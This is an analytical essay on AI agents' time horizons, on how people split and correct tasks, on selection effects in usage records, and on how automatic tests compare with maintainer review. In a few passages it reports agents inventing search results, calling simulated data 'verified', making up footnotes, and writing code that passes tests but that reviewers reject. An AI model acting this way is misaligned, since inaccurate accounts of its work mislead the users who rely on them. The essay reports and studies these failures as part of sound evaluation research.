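*agent economics a botec on feasibility* applies similar reasoning to tasks of different lengths. If the failure rate is constant, an agent with a time horizon of h needs an average of 2^(t/h) attempts to succeed once at a task of length t. Its cost per success therefore grows exponentially with task length, while a person's cost grows linearly. If one attempt costs a tenth of what a person would cost, an agent with a 2-hour horizon is cheaper on tasks up to about 6.6 hours. Reducing the cost of an attempt to a hundredth of the person's raises that limit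 to about 13 hours, as would doubling the horizon at the original cost.

This limit depends on the assumption of a constant failure rate. On the Bradley–Terry curve, the average number of attempts is only 1 + t/h, so the limits would be 18 hours at a tenth of a person's cost and 198 hours at a hundredth. Both calculations also assume that repeated attempts will eventually succeed. GPT-5 failed every run on a third of the tasks near its horizon, and retrying those might only have added to the cost.

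## How people split, steer and correct the work

Besides rerunning a model after a failure, a person can divide the job into parts, check each part before the next one begins, and tell the model what went wrong. This can let them finish tasks that the model would almost never complete in a single attempt.

### Splitting an eight-hour task

A shop wants its billing program to handle refunds, a job that would take a programmer eight hours. The AI model it uses has a 2-hour horizon. Assuming a constant failure rate, the model's chance of success halves with every two hours of work, or four times over the whole job, so its chance of finishing in one attempt is 0.5^4, or about 6%.

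The programmer splits the job into four two-hour stages: storing refunds in the database, calculating the amounts, sending the money back through the payment company, and adding a refund button for staff. Each stage has a 50% chance of success. If the programmer checks each stage, recognises every failure and has the model redo the stage from the last good version, a mistake in the database is fixed before the later stages build on it. Without these checks, splitting the job doesn't help, because the chance that all four stages succeed is still 0.5^4, or about 6%.

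With n stages, a chance p of success at each attempt and up to r retries per stage, the chance of finishing the job is:

P = (1 − (1 − p)^(r + 1))^n

One retry per stage raises each stage's chance of success to 75% and the whole job's to 32%. Two retries raise them to 87.5% and 59%. The table shows the results for larger and smaller stages.

| Stages | No retries | One retry per stage | Two retries per stage |
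|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 hours | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| 2 of 4 hours | 6% | 19% | 33% |
| 4 of 2 hours | 6% | 32% | 59% |
| 8 of 1 hour | 6% | 49% | 82% |
| 16 of 30 minutes | 6% | 66% | 94% |

Smaller stages work better, but they take more of the programmer's time. At ten minutes per check, sixteen stages need at least 2 hours 40 minutes of checking, a third of the time the job would take by hand.

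By the same formula, with two retries per stage, this model would have a 50% chance of completing a job of about 10 hours if it were split into two-hour stages, or about 27 hours if it were split into one-hour stages. Splitting and checking could therefore extend a 2-hour horizon to something like the 19 hours from Claude chats. But users spend only about 15 minutes on the average chat task, which leaves little time for such thorough checks.

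The gain would also be smaller on the logistic curve from the earlier examples, where a model with a 2-hour horizon already has a 23% chance of finishing an 8-hour job in one attempt.

### What reduces the gain

The 32% and 59% figures depend on the programmer catching every failure, the retries being independent, and the job dividing cleanly into four parts. The table shows the effect of relaxing these assumptions one at a time.

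| Situation | One retry per stage | Two retries per stage |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 32% | 59% |
| The programmer misses one failure in five | 24% | 37% |
| The programmer misses half of all failures | 15% | 19% |
| A third of stages always succeed, a third have a 50% chance, and a third always fail | 12% | 15% |
| Two of the four stages can't be separated | 25% | 44% |

A missed failure ruins the job because the programmer moves on instead of retrying. If the programmer misses one failure in five, the chance of finishing would be only 48% even with unlimited retries.

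People may miss many of an AI's failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that failed, the user gave no sign of a problem. Among failed conversations with more than one user message, the share was 50%. These figures are upper limits on how many failures users missed, since someone who notices a bad answer may close the window without replying. When Potts and Sudhof put 2,000 of the same requests to newer models, the failure rate fell from 42% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures again came without any sign of a problem, but these were single exchanges, so the user had no chance to object.

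A job is even less likely to succeed when retries fail for the same reason as the first attempt. The fourth row of the table uses a mix of certain, uncertain and impossible tasks that roughly matches GPT-5's results near its horizon. Retrying an impossible stage never works, so two retries raise the job's chance of success to only 15%.

A person who can explain why the stage failed may change that. If the programmer's explanation gives each otherwise impossible stage a 50% chance of success on each attempt after the first, the average stage again succeeds 75% of the time with one retry and 87.5% with two, which brings the whole job back to 32% and 59%. This is the main advantage of a correction over a plain retry, but it requires someone who understands the problem.

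Some work can't be split, because nobody can judge one part until the rest exists. METR's definition of a task excludes work that is easy to divide, so splitting should help less with METR's long tasks than with many of the long jobs people bring to a chat.

### Where errors enter long runs

Checks help most when they come early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built from seven models and three scaffolds. Claude drafted labels for each run, then two people reviewed the whole run and decided the final labels. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half had reached a point after which the agent never recovered, but it took until about step 16 for half to show any visible sign of failure.

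A person who waits for something to look wrong will therefore often be too late to save the agent's work. The typical Claude Code turn has about ten actions, so a user who reads the result of the first turn closely could catch many such errors while they are still easy to fix. The comparison is loose because the failed runs came from a benchmark and mostly used 2025 models.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them answering research questions. The error that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, the error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26%, the agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran.

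In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence contradicting the agent's mistaken belief appeared before the end, but agents acted on it in only 7 of them. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

When agents did respond to a problem, they usually retried or made a new plan, and no response fully removed the error. They typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so a retry could fail for the same reason. Returning an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule about when to stop.

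*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also estimates which checks would have reached the error. More than one could apply to the same run.

| Check | Share of failed runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| The task's goal and limits are fixed in writing at the start | 67% |
| The agent compares its beliefs with the outside world before acting | 43% |
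| A rule stops runs that are going nowhere | 40% |
| Every stored fact has a recorded source | 38% |
| A person reviews the work | 33% |

A user in a chat can do several of these jobs at once, for example by stating the goal clearly, reading the error log that the model skipped and stopping a loop. The low figure for human review is therefore weak evidence of what an attentive user could achieve. No person took part in these runs, and nobody reran them with the checks in place. A model also assigned all the labels, though in the runs that also had a human label, it placed the start of the error within one step of that label 59% of the time.

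*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents fail at long tasks because a single early mistake "is rarely caught and rarely reversed," not because they make more mistakes than on short tasks. If so, a person who catches the first serious error could help more than a moderately more accurate model would.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code examined how users and Claude divided the work in about 400,000 interactive sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, while execution decisions include which files to change and which commands to run.

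On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the refund job, the programmer would decide that staff must approve large refunds, and Claude would decide how to store the approvals. Claude took about 8 actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

A typical session has about four turns, so the user has about three chances to correct the work before it ends. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on half of all prompts, usually by correcting it or reporting a failure. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than in Anthropic's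 own records. In these sessions, then, noticing problems was mostly left to the user.

The amount of steering also depends on the product. The blog posts, for example, typically take 13 rounds in chat or Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code. For its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of work, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. Among conversations using Claude Sonnet models, the difference was still 0.26 points, so model choice explains only part of it.

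The report doesn't say whether 13 rounds produce a better blog post than one. Many of the extra rounds may be requests based on taste, such as asking for a livelier opening, which wouldn't help with a task that had a right answer.

### Expertise and success

If correction matters, people who know more about a task should get better results. In the Claude Code study, Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. An accountant who has never written Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task.

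Anthropic then compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and whether the user had a software job. A session counts as a judged success if Claude concludes that the user achieved their aim. A verified success also needs hard evidence, such as passing tests. A session has hit trouble if the transcript contains clear signs of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

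| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

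By the looser measure, the gap between novices and the rest grows from about 15 points to about 20 when a session runs into problems. This is consistent with knowledge helping people recognise and explain errors. Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to get most of the benefit.

A background in programming matters less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, but Anthropic notes that managers may simply be more likely to say when they have what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

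The largest weakness is that the expertise rating and the verdict on success come from the same transcript. A user may look like an expert because the session went smoothly, or like a novice because they struggled with a faulty answer. Rating expertise from the first message alone, or from the same person's earlier sessions, would reduce this problem. Anthropic's checks against automatic records support some of the labels. For example, over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. But these checks don't show that the expertise ratings are right.

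The study also stops at the end of the session, so it doesn't show whether anyone used the result. Baumann and colleagues could follow the code further because their logs link each session to the changes developers saved to the project. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote was saved. Some of the rest may have been useful experiments, but a session can end with passing tests and still produce code that nobody keeps.

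### Whether users learn to steer

Anthropic (2026) compared longer-term and newer users in its March Economic Index report, using conversations from one week in February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. They might have brought easier tasks, so Anthropic compared people within the same O*NET task and the same narrow cluster of requests. The difference fell to about 3 points, or about 4 when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and whether the use was for work.

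Experienced users were also more likely to go back and forth with Claude and less likely to hand over a whole task with one instruction. This is consistent with people learning to steer, but the same difference could also arise without anyone learning. For example, if half of new users succeed 75% of the time and the other half 55%, the average is 65%. If half of the less successful group gives up within six months and everyone else stays, the average rises to 68% even though no individual has improved.

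Anthropic acknowledges this survivorship problem, and also that early adopters may be more technical than later ones. Its controls account for differences in the tasks but not in who stayed. To correct for that, it would need to follow the same people from their first week, including those who left.

### When another turn helps

Benchmarks with simulated users can keep the tasks fixed while varying the conversation. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven coding agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks. A model played the user, often starting with a vague complaint and sometimes guessing the wrong cause. After every turn, the researchers tested the code, and the model used the results when writing the user's next message.

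| Model | Solved within 1 turn | Within 2 turns | Within 4 turns | Within 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32% | 47% | 67% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25% | 57% | 76% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 39% | 71% | 82% |

The best model on the first turn was not the best by the eighth, so models can rank differently on a single attempt than over a conversation.

The rise from 25% to 81% overstates the value of correction, because the first message left out information that the agent needed. In addition, 22 of the tasks contained a second bug that the user raised only later, so no agent could finish more than 69% of the tasks in one turn. On a separate set of published tasks with full instructions, the same three models solved between 62% and 79% in one turn. A clear first message could probably have included much of the information that the later turns added.

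*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested each model on 75 coding tasks, both with the full requirements given at once and with a vague request followed by further requirements from a simulated user. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of the tasks with full instructions but only 27% in conversation, where it took three times as many steps. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 48% to 25%.

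Runs often failed because the agent made a technical mistake or forgot a requirement from an earlier message. Less often, the simulated user never passed on a requirement, which accounted for about 12% of the failure labels.

UserSWE and SWE-INTERACT give the agent different information in each turn. In UserSWE, tests show what is still broken, and the session ends as soon as everything passes, much as in the splitting model with a programmer who recognises every failure. In SWE-INTERACT, the simulated user can read the code but not run it, and each message can add new demands. More turns help when they reveal an error, but can hurt when they mainly give the agent more to remember.

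This also makes it risky to judge the value of steering by the number of turns in real records. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of 109 tasks rebuilt from recorded sessions, found that stronger agents generally succeeded more often with fewer interventions. A long conversation may mean that the person steered carefully or that the model was struggling.

### How much of the gap between chat and API is feedback

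The feedback Anthropic points to could explain some of the 18-point difference in success between chats (67%) and API records (49%). To explain all of it, feedback would have to fix about 35% of the tasks that would otherwise fail. Evidence from Claude Code and UserSWE suggests this is possible, but two other explanations could also account for the difference.

The broad mix of subjects explains little of the difference in success between chats and API records. If software had made up half of the chats, roughly its share of API records, overall chat success would have fallen by only about 1.5 points. Harder tasks within each subject could explain more, but the published averages can't show how much.

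Some API records are also fragments of longer jobs. If 40% of the records were fragments and Claude judged only 24% of those successful, the remaining records would have a success rate of about 65%, nearly the same as chats. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic hasn't published the share of fragments, but feedback could in principle account for almost none of the gap between API records and chats.

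The pattern across task lengths also fits both explanations. By Anthropic's fitted lines, chats succeed about 10 percentage points more often than API requests on the shortest tasks, and about 20 points more often on tasks of over five hours. Feedback would widen the gap because long tasks leave more room for correction. API requests that each cover only part of a job would also widen it, because longer jobs need more requests and leave more unfinished pieces in the sample.

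Feedback probably explains a meaningful part of the gap, because users often correct agents and informed users do much better than others after trouble. The data are consistent with an effect anywhere from almost zero to about 16 points. Anthropic could narrow this range by judging its existing chats twice, once after Claude's first reply and again at the end. The difference would show how many failing tasks the later turns fixed, and each comparison would involve the same user and task, with a complete record.

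## Which tasks each measure contains

Benchmarks and records of real use both leave out a lot of work, and what they leave out can greatly change how capable a model appears.

### One model, four success rates

Suppose the shop has 100 programming tasks that would each take a person five hours. Forty are routine, such as adding another sales report to a program that already produces a dozen, and the model completes 90% of them. The other 60 are awkward, such as tracing a fault that appears only when many customers pay at once, and the model completes 20% of them. If the shop gave the model all 100 tasks, the model would complete 36 routine tasks and 12 awkward ones, a success rate of 48%.

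The programmers can predict fairly well which tasks the model will complete, so they give it all the routine tasks but only a quarter of the awkward ones. The model attempts 55 tasks and completes 39, or 71%. The table also shows two other ways of choosing from the same 100 tasks.

| Who chooses the tasks | Routine | Awkward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all tasks included) | 40 | 60 | 48% |
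| Users who avoid likely failures | 40 | 15 | 71% |
| Users who do half the routine work themselves | 20 | 60 | 38% |
| A benchmark maker who drops most tasks that models already pass | 10 | 60 | 30% |

Anthropic expects API customers to look for tasks they can automate and chat users to look for tasks that benefit from going back and forth. These choices could account for some of the difference between the 3.5-hour and 19-hour horizons.

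Users' selection of tasks could also make a horizon too short. By the earlier rule, a 15-minute attempt at a half-hour task is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%, but for a five-hour task anything above 5% is enough. Users who followed this rule would try AI on almost all their long tasks but only the most promising short ones, so the success rate in the records would fall faster with task length than it would across all their work. Users who had wasted an afternoon on a long task that failed might do the opposite. Anthropic's records don't show which habit is more common.

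### When a better model shows no improvement

Suppose a new model completes 50% of the awkward tasks instead of 20%. Across all 100 tasks, its success rate is 66%, up from 48%. The programmers notice the improvement and start bringing 36 of the awkward tasks instead of 15. The model now attempts 76 tasks and completes 54. The shop gets 15 more tasks done, but the success rate in its records is still 71%. On the benchmark in the table, the same improvement would raise the score from 30% to 56%.

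Anthropic's study of Claude Code gives some evidence that users bring it more demanding work over time. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. The estimated value rose 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it, so the increase wasn't only a shift from one kind of work to another. Anthropic considers the estimates too coarse to treat as actual dollar amounts but uses them to compare tasks over time.

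Success rates rose over the same months, so users' choices didn't cancel out the improvement. The sizes of the two changes help explain why. If price rose in proportion to human-alone time, a 27% increase would be about a third of a doubling. On a METR-style curve with a slope of 0.6, that would lower success by about 5 percentage points near the 50% mark. Meanwhile, the longest benchmark horizons grew from about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is more than two doublings.

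Users also give their more valuable work to stronger models. In February 2026, Anthropic found that chat users chose Opus, its most capable class of models at the time, for 34% of tasks typical of software developers but 12% of those typical of tutors. Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points in chats and 2.8 points in API records for every extra $10 in the hourly wage of people who do the task.

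This makes it misleading to compare models by their success rates in use. Suppose Opus completes 85% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weaker model completes 80% and 50%. If 70% of the tasks given to Opus are hard, but only 30% of those given to the weaker model are, Opus will have a lower overall success rate (about 68%, compared with 71%) even though it is better at both kinds of task.

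The tasks people bring to AI can get easier over time. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average wage for the tasks in Claude chats fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, partly because new users asked more simple questions about things like sports and the weather. Coding was also moving from chat to the API. The success rate in chats could therefore have risen without any improvement in the models.

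### What benchmark makers choose

METR's researchers mostly build tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years, according to a note by one of the 2025 METR paper's main authors. Most benchmark developers do the same, because a task that every model passes doesn't help compare them. Benchmarks built this way are harder than a random sample of work.

The need for automatic scoring, by contrast, makes METR's benchmark overstate what models can do in the real world. AI companies use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that a program can score, rewarding the attempts that score well. Any task suitable for the benchmark would also suit this training. To avoid the overstatement, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies use for training, which its researcher says is hard.

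The original suite was a good fit for language models in other ways too. Agents could do every task by typing commands and editing text. METR also had a person complete each task at least once to confirm that it was possible. Nobody checks that real requests are possible, so a user might ask for a sales forecast that the shop's data can't support.

### Horizons in other fields

Most of METR's tasks involve software, so its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also estimated horizons for other kinds of work, using published scores from nine existing benchmarks. For benchmarks that reported only one overall score per model, METR assumed the slope of about 0.6 from its own suite and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. On its own suite, this shortcut usually gave horizons within 25% of those from the full method.

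| Field | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest maths | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |

In OSWorld, the benchmark for desktop programs, agents look at a screen and use a mouse and keyboard. Its developers attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate clicks. Horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure, so inaccurate clicks probably weren't the only cause of the short horizons on OSWorld.

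A horizon measured across several fields may not describe any of them. Suppose half of an office worker's tasks are software tasks, for which a model has a five-hour horizon, and half involve operating programs on a screen, for which it has a five-minute horizon. With a slope of 0.6 in each field, the model would complete 80% of the one-hour software tasks but only 10% of the one-hour screen tasks. The horizon for the mix would be about 39 minutes, which is far too short for the software tasks and far too long for the screen tasks.

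Success would also fall more slowly with task length in the mix than in either field. The success rate in the mix would be 74% for five-minute tasks and 26% for five-hour tasks, a slope of about 0.35. Claude chats cover thousands of O*NET tasks, so a mix of fields could partly explain why their success rate falls so slowly.

Agents have since become better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, with a simulated running time of about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people, so these running times don't give one, but the tasks are probably much longer than the two-minute tasks typical of the original OSWorld.

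### When longer tasks aren't harder

A time horizon is useful only if longer tasks are harder for the model. METR found that this relationship is weak for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, its success would fall to 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. METR suggests this is because a longer video doesn't add many steps to the question.

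Price can be an equally poor predictor of whether a model will complete a task. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance software jobs that includes each job's price. More expensive jobs should usually take longer, so METR expected models to fail them more often, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with price. METR's researcher still couldn't explain this in January 2026. This is also a reason for caution about the rising value of Claude Code sessions, because Anthropic estimated that value from freelance prices, and more expensive work may not be harder for Claude.

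METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if most models had a slope below 0.25, because task length is then too weakly related to difficulty. By my calculation from Anthropic's fitted lines, the slope is about 0.1 in chats and 0.18 in API records, so neither would meet METR's cutoff. The comparison is rough because Anthropic averages its results by O*NET task, which may make the slopes shallower.

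Success can also decline slowly with task length when users don't choose the tasks. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the O*NET catalogue and gave them to 41 models. People with experience of the work judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. The models succeeded 60% of the time, and their success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. On the fitted curve, success would fall to 50% for tasks that take about 100 hours.

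The slope was a quarter of the one that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data. The slope for computing and mathematical tasks alone was almost as shallow, so the field of work doesn't explain the gap. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks also made little difference. To explain the whole gap, the workers' estimates of task length would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5, which Mertens and colleagues consider implausible.

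They suggest that the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks mostly have a right answer, while many office tasks can be done acceptably in several ways. But the study also filtered its tasks, using GPT-4 to remove those on which AI seemed unlikely to save at least 10% of the time. Each remaining task had to fit in a single prompt with all the necessary information. The models also had to answer in no more than 700 words, so the written versions of some week-long tasks may have required much less work than the real tasks do.

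### Messy tasks

Real work often has complications that benchmarks leave out. For the 2025 paper, METR's researchers listed 16 of them, including mistakes that can't be undone, surroundings that change while the agent works, and the lack of an automatic score. They gave each of the longer tasks one point per complication. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

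Each extra point lowered success by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. Fixing the double charge on the shop's live system could score three points higher than fixing it on the test machine, because customers keep paying during the repair, a wrong refund may be irreversible, and nobody has written a program to check the result. A model with a 35% chance of success on the test machine would then have about an 11% chance on the live system.

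This estimate is uncertain. It could exaggerate the effect because the researchers chose complications they expected to cause trouble for the models of the time. In one small test, they gave files meaningless names and made the instructions vaguer. People's time on the task rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had included a search term that often led o1 to look for the wrong thing.

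Messiness didn't seem to slow progress. Among tasks under an hour, success rates on both the messier and the cleaner ones rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. METR didn't test tasks as messy as the messiest real work, though, so messiness may still slow progress there.

### Why hour-long work wasn't automated

In 2025, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour, the research group Epoch AI asked in an essay why people still did so many tasks that take less than an hour, such as writing emails. It gave three main reasons: horizons differ between fields, most work needs a success rate well above 50%, and real tasks are hard to separate from the rest of a person's job.

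The essay cites a rough calculation for chess to show how much horizons depend on the field. If researchers had measured horizons on chess alone, computers in the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, but nobody would have concluded that they could do a day's office work.

Tasks like writing email are hard to separate from their context. A model can write a polite reply to a job offer in seconds, but it has no information about whether the recipient wants the job or when they are free to talk. A follow-up to a meeting depends on what people said there. Giving a model all this information could mean recording in-person conversations, which raises privacy and security problems.

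METR gives similar reasons why even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate every job. Its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, it says, and their lengths in hours reflect how long they would take someone new to the project. METR's note on the method's limits adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the work AI can take over. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

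Later evidence suggests that covering more fields isn't enough to make a benchmark predict automation. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on work from 44 occupations, and by early 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the effect on the economy was still small. This fits the essay's argument about separating tasks, because benchmark tasks come with a clear request and the material the model needs. The effect may also be small because companies need time to adopt new tools.

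For the 2026 article, an Epoch AI researcher gave agents three tasks from the researcher's own job. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the model's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article, but after about 40 comments it still had so many small errors that the researcher preferred to start again. The third task was to copy a finished article into two publishing systems, which takes the researcher about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text into one system but made up the footnotes.

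The copying task was far shorter than Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours on METR's benchmark, but it required using programs on a screen, and horizons for that kind of task were much shorter. The trial is weak evidence about office work in general because one person chose three tasks that were likely to be hard for AI, spent at most an hour on each, and used models that companies have since replaced with stronger ones.

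### How to correct for selection

The most direct correction would be to record the tasks that people don't bring to AI. A sample of workers could list all their tasks for a week, and researchers could then run the model on a random selection of the ones the workers did without AI. At the shop, the model completes 71% of the 55 tasks that the programmers bring to it. If tests showed that it completes 20% of the other 45, the correct rate for all 100 tasks would be 48%.

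A list of the tasks missing from the records would set limits on the model's overall success rate, even if nobody tested the model on them. The rate would be 39% if the model failed all 45 missing tasks and 84% if it completed them all. That range is wide, but it shows how uncertain the overall rate is, which the 71% success rate in the records does not.

Researchers could also have workers list their tasks in advance, then randomly choose which ones the workers do with AI. The success rate on those tasks would be a fair estimate of the rate for the whole list. It wouldn't cover tasks that people left off the list, which is a problem when some developers refuse to work without AI.

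An AI company could separate the effect of better models from the effect of harder requests by running its old and new models on the same stored requests. This would work best for requests that need only one reply. In a longer chat, the user's second message responds to the old model's reply, so it might not make sense after the new model's reply.

Adjusting the records to match the mix of jobs in the economy would help less. For example, a company could give more weight to legal work if lawyers rarely used its product. But the shop's routine and awkward tasks are all five-hour programming tasks, and many would fall under the same O*NET entry, so adjusting for field or length would not reveal that the programmers had held back most of the awkward ones.

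In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions. The survey is a step towards recording the work people never bring to Claude, because it asks about their whole jobs. But it collects opinions about broad shares of their work rather than a list of tasks, so researchers can't test whether Claude would complete the tasks people didn't bring to it.

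## Who decides that a task is finished

A success rate depends on who judges the work. Programs score most benchmark tasks, while in Anthropic's usage data an AI model judges success from the transcript. An expert reviewer or the user might judge the same work differently, which would change the time horizon.

### Four judges of one repair

Suppose Claude stops the shop's double charges by making the billing program refuse any second charge to the same customer on the same day. The duplicates stop, but customers who buy twice in a day are no longer charged for their second purchase.

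An automatic test runs the program and compares the result with what the evaluator expected. A repair that stops duplicate charges but mishandles genuine second purchases will pass if the evaluator tested only for duplicate charges. An expert who reads the code would probably notice the problem and reject the repair. The programmer who asked for it is in a hurry, sees that the duplicate charges have stopped, and ends the conversation. A transcript classifier then labels the conversation a success because it contains a plausible repair and no complaint.

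All four judges can make mistakes in both directions:

| Judge | Basis for the verdict | Why bad work may pass | Why good work may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | The program's behaviour in the cases tested | The fault is outside those cases | The test accepts only one solution |
| Expert reviewer | The code and how it fits the project | The fault shows only when the program runs | Reviewers differ in taste and standards |
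| Transcript classifier | The conversation | The answer looks right and nobody objects | The work ended outside the conversation |
| User | The result, as far as they check it | They don't know what is missing | They dislike a correct answer |

Tests borrowed from open-source projects are sometimes too strict. OpenAI explains that developers wrote them to check one specific change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions.

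### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with expert review on the same work. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). A METR-style curve with the model's horizon of 59 minutes and a slope of 0.6 predicts about 44% for tasks of 1.3 hours, so by the tests alone these issues were about as hard as benchmark tasks of the same length.

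METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's solutions, and none was ready to add to its project. Four had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting errors, and one didn't do the main job correctly. Both projects are large and have high standards, so the same code might have been acceptable in a smaller project.

In March, METR (2026) published a larger study in which actual maintainers judged the work. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes to 95 of the problems. The fixes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each fix. They decided whether they would accept it and, if they wouldn't, gave a main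 reason.

Of the 296 fixes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. In the main results, the researchers counted every fix that failed the tests as rejected by the maintainers too. This seems reasonable, because the 31 failing fixes covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid one among them for only one problem.

Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so the study also included 47 fixes written by people, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To correct for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's fixes, its corrected score would be 50%.

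After the correction for inconsistent reviewers, maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. The published figures imply that about 56% of the models' fixes passed the tests, while maintainers would have accepted about 21%, or 31% with the correction. Even with the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed.

The correction assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI code as often as good human code. They may have recognised some of the human fixes, which were already part of their projects. In that case 68% is too high, and the corrected scores for the models are too low. The human fixes may also have gone through several rounds of comments before the projects first accepted them, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. For this reason METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do.

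Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the reported problem or broke something else. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of these failures varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had barely more fixes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it wrote working fixes with poor code quality for many problems on which the older model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

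Maintainers' fussiness over small details doesn't explain the whole gap. The researchers also tried a looser standard, counting a fix as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human fixes met that standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their scores on the tests.

### What a stricter judge does to a time horizon

The same study estimated each model's 50% time horizon twice, first with the tests as judge and then with the maintainers.

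| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

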